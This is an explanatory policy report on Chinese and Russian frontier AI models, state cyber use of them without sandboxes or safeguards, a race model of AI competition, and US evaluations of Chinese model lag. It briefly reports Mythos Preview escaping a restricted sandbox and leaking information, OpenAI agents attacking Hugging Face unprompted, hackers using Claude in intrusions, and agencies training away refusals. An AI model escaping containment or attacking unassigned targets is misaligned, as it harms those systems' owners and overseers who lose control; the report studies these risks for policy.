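# Chinese and Russian frontier AI models and the risks of state use without containment or safeguards

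## The models, the states and the terms

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. As of October 2026, American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest ones. Several Chinese companies are some months behind, and two Russian companies train large models of their own. The skill that makes these models useful for writing and repairing software also makes them useful for breaking into it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists China and Russia, along with Iran and North Korea, as countries whose state-sponsored hackers already threaten civilian and military infrastructure. For these reasons, concern has grown quickly since the spring of 2026 that Beijing or Moscow might use a very capable model on live networks without the limits that commercial developers place on theirs.

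### Who builds the models

Five Chinese developers matter most. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese commentary from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Alibaba, the retail and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes Hy. All five are companies, not state laboratories, but they have close ties to the government. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes regular informal contact between developers and regulators, and expects that a lab with a dangerous new model would seek quiet approval before releasing it.

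In Russia the field is smaller and closer to the state. State-controlled Sberbank, the country's largest bank, makes GigaChat. Yandex, best known for its search engine, trains the other main family of models. Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told the Reuters reporters Fabrichnaya and Bryanski that countries with their own national language models are forming a new "nuclear club", and he counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI technology. His remark does not address how strong those countries' models are.

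### Weights, agents and safeguards

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. The leading American models are closed. Chinese developers have published many of theirs, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, although ChinaTalk notes that some developers have begun to keep models closed to earn money from them.

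The developer of a closed model can see requests, refuse them and close accounts. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do none of this, and a user with some skill can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses anything. That user might be a Russian agency running a Chinese model. Hardware is still an obstacle because the largest models need racks of specialized servers, but it is a much smaller one for a government than for a lone criminal.

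An agent is a model connected to tools such as a browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, uses a language model to answer emails, manage calendars and book hotels for the user. It became so popular in China that the big cloud companies rushed to release their own versions, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). The same arrangement becomes a hacking tool when the task is to search for weak passwords.

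Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. Safeguards limit what a model will help with. They include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering requests and answers, removing dangerous material from training data and, in the broad sense of the word, restricting who has access to the model.

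### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

All of this was fairly abstract until April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called Claude Mythos Preview "strikingly capable" at computer security tasks. Over a few weeks, the company used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let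 an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic says nearly all of this happened without human steering.

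Anthropic responded to its own finding with Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. By June the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

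Most of the claims about Mythos Preview come from Anthropic, the company that sells it. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quotes security experts who took the model's capabilities seriously but did not accept the most alarming conclusions. The one independent check, by the British government's AI Security Institute, showed a real improvement, but a smaller one than the headlines suggested. Mythos Preview did better than any earlier model at hacking exercises and multi-step attacks but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports.

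Anthropic said that some of the hacking ability came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. This matters more for China and Russia than the list of bugs does. If Anthropic is right, a developer that is only trying to build a better programming assistant may end up with a cyberweapon, and a state that wants one need not commission it.

"Mythos-level" has since become shorthand for a model about as good at finding and exploiting software flaws as Anthropic's 2026 Mythos models. The term is imprecise because it could refer to Mythos Preview or its successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and a rival may match one of them on one test but trail badly on another.

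### First reactions in China and Russia

Two weeks after the announcement, neither Beijing nor Moscow had made a major public statement, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China was not familiar with the specifics and supported a peaceful, secure and open cyberspace.

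Few Chinese commentators doubted the company's claims. ChinaTalk describes the mood as slightly grudging respect. An anonymous security researcher told the technology outlet X.PIN that the model would mainly lower the skill needed for an attack, and thought it sensible to let large companies check their own systems first. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, was more cynical and said a company with such a model could collect protection money from everyone it had frightened. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were the most worried. They pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the software in which Mythos Preview had found holes, but that Chinese security firms had no part in Glasswing and would have to find and patch those holes themselves.

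Officials apparently came to share that worry. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Beijing feared Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon and resented being denied even ordinary use of it.

The Russian commentary was more dramatic and more suspicious. Украина.ру's *Проект Mythos* (2026), an article on a Russian news site, compared the effect of the announcement to a nuclear explosion. It cited test results in some detail, including that Mythos completely took over ten fully updated programs, while Anthropic's previous model took over none. It also raised the possibility that the whole affair was an elaborate hoax meant to turn fear into market value and subsidies. By June the concern had become more specific. Antipov (2026), in *Самую закрытую модель Anthropic дали разведке*, reported on the Russian site SecurityLab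 that the US National Security Agency was planning cyber operations with Mythos.

People in both countries mostly saw themselves as potential targets of an American tool. That is evidence of a motive to build an equivalent, but it doesn't show whether either state could build one or how it would use it.

### Four limits that a state could keep or drop

Unsandboxed state deployment means that a government body uses a capable model on live networks, without isolation and with safeguards weakened or removed. The term can be confusing because people who call a model "unrestricted" may mean that it lacks any of four separate limits.

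Isolation during testing keeps a model away from outside systems while its developers find out what it can do. This isolation can fail. According to ChinaTalk, Mythos Preview got out of a restricted sandbox and leaked information to the open internet. Isolation also has to end before a real cyber operation, because a model that spies on a foreign ministry must be able to reach the ministry's network. Every such operation is therefore unsandboxed in the literal sense, whoever runs it, so it is more useful to know how carefully the operator tested the model beforehand and which other limits remain.

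Restricted access means limiting who may use a model. Examples include Glasswing and the American directive of June 2026 that briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

Safeguards in or around a model limit what it will do for the people who have access. Anthropic's June releases show how much these safeguards can vary while the underlying technology stays the same. Lenta.ru's *Пентагон испугался Mythos* explains that Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, passes requests about cybersecurity, biology or defense to an older and weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5, for approved users, runs without some of those filters. Since October 6, Anthropic has offered vetted security professionals three tiers of access to its models with reduced filters, which it justifies on the grounds that access is more tightly restricted.

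Human authorization requires a person to approve each operation before the model carries it out. The Bank of Russia, for instance, advises financial firms that use AI in high-risk processes such as payments to have an employee confirm the operation. Hackers can use a model with or without this approval. In September 2026 Anthropic reported disrupting a state-linked group, meaning hackers whom a government, company or researcher attributes to a state. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Anthropic linked the activity to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude to run commands in victims' networks under human direction, and in other operations let it work almost alone, according to protv.md's *Hackerii cu legături în Rusia au folosit modelul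 de IA „Claude”*.

A state deployment can have some of the four without the others. A ChinaTalk scenario describes a future Z.ai model, GLM 6, that turns out to be as good at hacking as Mythos. The government takes the full version for its own use, including defense, and the public gets a deliberately weakened one. The scenario leaves further details open, but an intelligence unit could test the full model for weeks on an isolated network and give access only to vetted staff. It could then train away the model's refusals, and its commander could approve a list of target ministries and let the agents choose every further step. This unit would have kept isolation in testing and restricted access more strictly than any American company does, but it would have dropped safeguards and step-by-step authorization. This would clearly be unsandboxed state deployment, as it would be if an American agency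 did the same.

### Three dangers

The obvious danger is a deliberate attack, in which a state picks a target and uses the model to help break in. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, because turning a flaw into a working attack took expert time. A model that does this in minutes or hours removes much of that constraint. The four limits offer little protection against an attack the government wants, because the government sets them.

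An operation can also spread beyond its target by accident. In 2017 the malware NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, entered Ukraine through an accounting program and then crippled shipping and drug companies far outside the country. NotPetya was ordinary code that followed its instructions. An agent that picks its own steps adds another way for an operation to go beyond its target, and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has urged policymakers to treat Mythos Preview as a problem of losing control as well as of misuse. Careful testing and human authorization help most against accidental spread, but they take time that a service in a hurry may not want to spend.

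Theft or leakage puts the tool in someone else's hands. NotPetya relied partly on an exploit that, by most accounts, had leaked from the National Security Agency. At least one group got unauthorized access to Mythos Preview within weeks, through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. A developer can close off that kind of access but cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a slower form of leakage, and Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. Restricting access is the main defense, and a secretive state has every reason to be strict about it. But a government could guard its model very well against theft and still use it recklessly.

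How serious these dangers are depends first on how advanced China's models are. The usual measure is capability lag, the number of months between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese or Russian model reaching it. According to a ChinaTalk podcast, forecasts for a Chinese Mythos-class model range from the end of 2026 (Z.ai's cofounder) to February 2027 (the research group IAPS). The danger also depends on whether Russia is building anything comparable. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026), a commentary, answers that it is not. The third question is whether either state, if it had such a model, would restrict it less than American developers and agencies restrict theirs. This is the hardest of the three to settle from outside because security services, unlike companies, don't publish their models or their rules.

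## The argument that states will restrict dangerous capabilities less

Many people who worry about a Chinese or Russian Mythos-level model expect that either state would use it with fewer limits than a company would. Written out in full, the reasoning looks like this:

1. A state gains from offensive capability.
2. It bears few of the costs that fall on foreigners.
3. A state that is behind gives up caution to catch up.
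4. Secret programs face no press, courts or customers.
5. So a state will use a capable model with fewer limits than a company would.

### Who holds the premises

Hardly anyone disputes that states gain from offensive capability. Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt (2022), wrote that China and Russia were already using new technologies to watch their own populations and manipulate information. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his main concern is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or very deep repression at home.

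But Amodei thinks democracies gain too. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues that they should use AI for defense in every way that does not make them more like their adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at a government's own citizens. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he considers the same tools legitimate against autocracies abroad, and wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." The same reasoning would give Beijing a good reason to want the capability.

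Writers more often assume the claim about harm abroad than argue for it. ChinaTalk comes closest to spelling it out, in a scenario where Beijing keeps a Mythos-level model secret and uses it against Paraguay, then poorer neighbors and eventually Europe. It leaves the United States alone because American defenders have had comparable tools for months and Beijing does not want to inflame relations. Even in this scenario, then, Beijing considers the consequences for itself and chooses victims that can't impose any.

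The claim is weaker still for attacks that spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Chinese and Russian companies would bear some of those losses.

The people who talk most about an AI race are mainly Americans, and most of them are arguing about how cautious the United States should be. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China," so every month counted. Trump himself said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Reuters, as cited in Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper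 advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that many of these people stand to gain from government contracts and lighter regulation, and that the story may misrepresent China's aims. They could still be right, but their statements are evidence of how Americans respond to a rival close behind them, and very weak evidence of whether Chinese officials are giving up caution.

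Nury Turkel of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that American models face scrutiny through legal challenge, public transparency and independent oversight, and that none of these exist under Chinese censorship. He is comparing commercial models, though. A classified American program has no ordinary customers either, and reporters see little of it, although Congress and the courts keep some access.

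Irene Zhang, a ChinaTalk contributor, thinks China could run such a program in secret. She points to the Mao-era nuclear and satellite program, where some researchers could not speak about their work for decades, and to the secret industrial cities China built in its remote west. A model is easier to hide than a city, and nobody outside China has a confident estimate of its computing power. Concealing the researchers would be harder, because China has few top AI researchers, they know each other, and many have worked abroad.

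Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the limits hinder the state. The argument is strongest for safeguards, such as refusals to write attack code, because an intelligence service has no use for a model that refuses to do intelligence work. It is weaker for testing and human authorization, which also protect the state's operations, and it fails for restricted access, which a secretive state wants anyway.

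The conclusion also compares states with companies, not China with the United States. The argument shows that Chinese or Russian services would be less careful than American ones only if its premises apply more strongly to them. That is plausible for the premises about scrutiny and being behind, but much less plausible for those about the gains from hacking and indifference to foreigners.

### A race in which caution costs the lead

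*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the idea that competitors give up caution. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

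Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do.

For example, suppose that the leader has a capability of 1.0, the laggard has 0.8, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both take full precautions, the leader wins by 0.2. The laggard can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. Whether that is worth it depends on how careful the leader is:

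| Leader's safety | Laggard must go just below | Laggard's payoff if it cuts safety and wins | Laggard's payoff if it lets the leader win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

When the leader is fully careful, the laggard does better by accepting a one-in-five chance of disaster than by losing. The leader anticipates this and cuts its own safety to stay ahead. The laggard undercuts it again, and this continues until the leader lowers its safety to 0.4. The laggard would then have to take so much risk to win that winning is no better than losing, so it gives up and the leader wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

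When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could have been completely safe. So although the laggard is the one threatening to cut corners, any disaster comes from the leader. People who cite the race as a reason to fear China tend to leave this out.

The paper's formulas also show what makes a race more dangerous. If each team's capability is set at random between 0 and 0.5, and two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster is 83 percent. Halving the enmity lowers it to 67 percent, while having five fully hostile teams instead of two raises it to 92 percent. A wider range of capabilities reduces the danger because skill then matters more relative to risk-taking.

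More surprisingly, information about capability raises the risk. If the two hostile teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster drops from 83 to 75 percent. This complicates the premise about secrecy, because a secret program escapes criticism but also gives its rivals less reason to panic. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

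The race model has a single prize that goes to whoever is first, whereas governments with hacking tools can go on hacking each other for decades. "Safety" in the model means precautions taken while building an AI, so the result applies more to rushed testing than to whether an agency removes an AI's refusals. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, one commenter objected that a team needs some safety to be effective in the real world. That seems right for espionage, where an AI agent that strays from its target can expose the whole operation. Another suggestion there was to add a government regulator to the model. This might change the result for a company, but a security service is part of the government that would be regulating it.

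The model also assumes that a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0. If most of the damage from the laggard's failures fell on foreigners and left the laggard with 0.5 instead, winning at a safety level of 0.2 would be worth 0.6 to it rather than 0.2. It would no longer give up where the table shows it giving up. This extension isn't in the paper, but it shows how indifference to foreigners and the pressure to catch up reinforce each other.

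The argument applies differently to Russia than to China. A team whose gap to the leader is as large as its enmity gains nothing by cutting safety, because even reckless haste would not make winning worthwhile. If Russia is as far behind as Kiselev claims, the race gives it little reason to train a dangerous model carelessly. But it could still run someone else's open-weight model carelessly, which doesn't require winning a race.

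### Why a regime might lock the model up

There are also good reasons to expect an authoritarian state to be stricter than a democracy.

The Chinese Communist Party fears losing control, and a model that can break into any computer system threatens that control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A month earlier Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the country's main planning agency, had promised to do more to prevent AI risks. Zhang thinks releasing a dangerous model without restrictions would be out of character for such a conservative system.

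However, Hanania questions this view in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* by asking why a state that inspires so much caution about a video game is not already trying to slow AI research. The Chinese version of a trailer for Grand Theft Auto 6 blurred out smoking, dancing and cleavage, probably because the publisher censored itself in advance. One possible answer is that the experts qualified to brief the leadership on AI also have a stake in its success, as another ChinaTalk contributor notes.

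Publishing the weights would also make the model available to the regime's enemies at home. In ChinaTalk's scenario of a secret national model, the security services block release because Uyghur separatists and followers of the banned Falun Gong movement could otherwise run the model on rented cloud servers and hack as well as the police can. Chinese state-owned companies are notoriously easy to break into and might be among the first victims. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, makes the political argument that the benefits of openness, such as goodwill abroad and trouble for American AI companies, are spread thinly across the government, while the harms fall on a paranoid security apparatus that will fight to avoid them.

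A secret weapon is also more valuable when few people have it. An unknown flaw in a widely used program is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it. If everyone has the same model, anyone can use it to find that flaw. Chinese strategists use the term "assassin's mace" for a hidden weapon that lets a weaker side surprise a stronger one. Schneider doubts that Xi would give one away for good publicity.

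Finally, officials may delay a release to avoid blame. In a milder ChinaTalk scenario, regulators tell ministries to evaluate a new model before anyone deploys it, and the evaluations continue for months. Officials don't want to be blamed for approving a model that someone uses to hack the power grid, while none of them would lose their job over missed productivity growth. The pressure to catch up eventually leads to a release, but only after American models have moved further ahead, and the safeguards are perhaps too strong. The race model leaves out this kind of delay because it treats the laggard as a single decision-maker with no bureaucracy to persuade.

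### Limits on the public and limits on the state

All four reasons explain why a government would keep a dangerous model away from other people, but they are much weaker evidence of how the government would use the model itself.

In ChinaTalk's milder scenario, cautious officials delay the release while the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, is already searching for flaws to exploit overseas. The scenario shows how a government can be strict with its own public without restraining itself abroad.

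Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Locked Down* that states normally restrict dangerous technologies and then deploy them themselves. Governments first disarmed warlords and aristocrats, and later restricted tanks, missiles and supercomputers in much the same way. His main current example is the United States, where officials have limited the strongest models to trusted partners and moved control over AI policy toward the intelligence agencies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly criticizes the restriction of access after Mythos for concentrating capability in a few companies and American agencies. China and Russia are therefore not unusual in wanting dangerous tools for themselves.

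Some of the reasons to restrict dangerous capabilities also apply to the state's own use of them, but only to a limited extent. An officer whose AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese bank will have to answer to his superiors, even if the press never hears of it. He therefore has a reason to test the agent and keep it off domestic networks, but little reason to worry about damage to a bank in Brazil. A state that wants to protect a secret weapon also has a reason to use it rarely, because each operation gives defenders something to study. But a service can use a model rarely and still let it choose every step of an operation.

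Much of the disagreement about China comes from people answering different questions. The premises about secrecy and harm abroad concern the state's own use of these models, while the regime-security argument is mostly about everyone else's, so both could be correct. Neither a ban on releasing a Mythos-level model nor a Chinese company's publication of one would show how careful Beijing's hackers or the Ministry of State Security would be.

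### How long can democracies slow down?

The expectation that China will be less careful directly affects American policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he stresses that this does not mean halting training. His reasons were that AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. He wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

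Amodei argues that democracies can slow down without China by no more than the American lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, which he assumes will not slow down, would pull ahead. To make that lead as large as possible, he asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Beijing was not receptive. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto).

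The race model supports part of Amodei's reasoning, since a larger lead lets the leader be safer. It also supports reducing enmity, which export controls probably increase.

A bigger problem is that the American lead may be shorter than the time Amodei wants. He writes that an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at about six to seven months. By his own rule, then, democracies acting alone could gain perhaps half of the first year, and the rest would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with Beijing.

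The rule also assumes that American delays use up a fixed lead, which may not be true. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, and ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for six more months before release, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or on automated research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate depends on how much copying helps, but if it is even roughly right, Amodei's ceiling is too low.

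Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organization GovAI, replied to Amodei by asking, "How far ahead is far ahead?" People in Washington had told Qian that they would be more comfortable with pacing once the United States had widened its lead, but none of them could say how wide the lead had to be. Their implicit answer seemed to be that larger is always better. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win. They often cite its talent, electricity or data, which Qian thinks matter little within the period of a slowdown. Qian calls this more a psychological problem than one of capability, and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

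Bauschard (2026) had asked similar questions in *The Race to What?*, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked which capabilities it had to lead in, by how much and for how long.

In the race model, the leader can be fully safe once its lead is as large as the enmity between the teams. But nobody can measure enmity in months, so the model cannot be used to calculate how long a real lead must be. Qian's objection does not show that a lead is useless, and the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* reasonably lists unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes among the ways that restraint can backfire. But a policy of slowing down once the lead is large enough needs to specify how large that is, or at least provide a test that the lead could pass, because otherwise it is hard to distinguish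 from a policy of never slowing down.

### What each side expects to see

The two arguments lead to different expectations, although not everywhere:

| Where to look | If states restrict dangerous capabilities less | If fear for the regime comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a Mythos-level Chinese model | No firm prediction, since a reckless state may still hoard the model | Ministries get it first, and the public gets a weakened version late or never |
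| Testing when American models pull further ahead | Officials cut it short | Officials prolong it until someone senior takes responsibility |
| Hacking by state-linked groups | Agents choose more of the steps as models improve, with refusals removed | Little prediction about safeguards, but operations are few and stay away from domestic networks |
| After an attack spreads by accident, as NotPetya did | The service keeps its methods if the victims are foreign | The service tightens approval if domestic networks suffered |
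| American agencies | They drop safeguards too, but keep more limits where courts and Congress can see them | They let more outsiders use dangerous models than Beijing does |

ChinaTalk's contributors have put odds on how a Chinese Mythos would be released. Schneider gives 65 percent to a staged release that starts with ministries and trusted companies, 20 percent to an ordinary public release and 15 percent to a model that stays inside the state. Zhang considers a secret model most likely, at 45 percent. Another contributor gives it 10 percent and each of the other two outcomes 45 percent, partly because Moonshot released Kimi K3 without any visible scrutiny. A staged release or a secret model would support the regime-security argument, but neither would show how many limits the Ministry of State Security puts on its own copy.

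## How far Chinese models trail on general tests

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's new open-weight flagship, V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models on the market. DeepSeek's own test results put it only about two months behind. By July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, some American commentators said the gap had closed. People disagree mostly about which tests to use and how to convert scores into months, and hardly anyone disputes the scores themselves.

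### From test scores to months

CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five domains. Developers can find most of these tasks online, but two benchmarks are held out, meaning their tasks are not public. One is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The other is PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. The table compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April.

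| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
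| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall rating | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

A simple average of these percentages would count an easy task as much as a hard one. CAISI instead borrowed a method from the design of school exams, called item response theory. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each task has a difficulty, *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

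*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI's software looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models solved which tasks, and puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

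GPT-5.5's rating is 460 points higher than DeepSeek's, so its odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93 percent of the time. On one that DeepSeek solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 58 percent of the time. Where DeepSeek succeeds nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 has little room to do better. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true odds ratio is probably between 10 and 16.

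These ratios apply to single tasks, and the gap on a whole benchmark looks smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, GPT-5.5's overall odds of success are only 4.4 times DeepSeek's. A benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models find easy and some that neither can do, which bring their overall scores closer together.

CAISI converted the gap from points to months by checking when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months earlier. The lag in months depends on how fast American models were improving. They gained roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that gain had taken twice as long, DeepSeek would have been 16 months behind with the same disadvantage on every task.

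### Why DeepSeek's own results look better

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. There is no sign that DeepSeek made up its numbers. CAISI reran one of the tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result.

The table shows where the disagreement comes from. DeepSeek is within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, and it beats Opus 4.6 on four of those six. It trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), none of which was in DeepSeek's report.

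One explanation is that public test questions end up in training data and developers tune their models to do well on famous benchmarks. This fits DeepSeek's weak results on the two held-out benchmarks. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center makes a similar point about distillation. She compares it to schools that teach students to pass tests, where students can get great scores without the learning behind them.

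It doesn't explain the third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, because CAISI does not count that benchmark as held out. It is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a platform run by Arizona State University. DeepSeek may be worse at long practical tasks than at exam questions. For a state that wants to hack, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because breaking into a foreign ministry's network is a long practical task on an unfamiliar system. The benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly are therefore probably the more relevant ones.

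CAISI had found a similar split five months earlier, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. It reported that Kimi scored 93.1 percent on a mathematics competition, ahead of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and came within a point of both on a broad test of academic knowledge. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, Kimi scored 56.2 percent, while Opus 4 scored 66.7 percent despite being more than five months older. On hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent and Kimi 40 percent. CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months, which would have been hard to do meaningfully because Kimi was at the frontier on some tests and at least half a year behind on others.

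### Objections to CAISI's estimate

The most common objection is that CAISI is part of the US government and has an interest in the result. One commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thought DeepSeek was probably just well tuned for public benchmarks. The commenter also offered a less charitable explanation, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. They would not be surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation reached the opposite conclusion.

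Strictly speaking, this objection applies only to PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, built ARC-AGI-2. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's model with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and it committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it couldn't have picked tests afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad. The original choice could still have been biased, and nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench until CAISI publishes the description it has promised.

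A better objection is that the eight-month lag depends on the mix of skills CAISI tested and how it weighted them. CAISI counts each of the five domains equally. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks makes up a fifth of the total, while three mathematics benchmarks share a fifth. As a result, the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst carry about half the weight. CAISI also estimated the cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. A set of tests with more science and less hacking would have produced a shorter lag, but it would also have been less useful, because benchmarks on which every strong model scores 96 percent can't distinguish those models.

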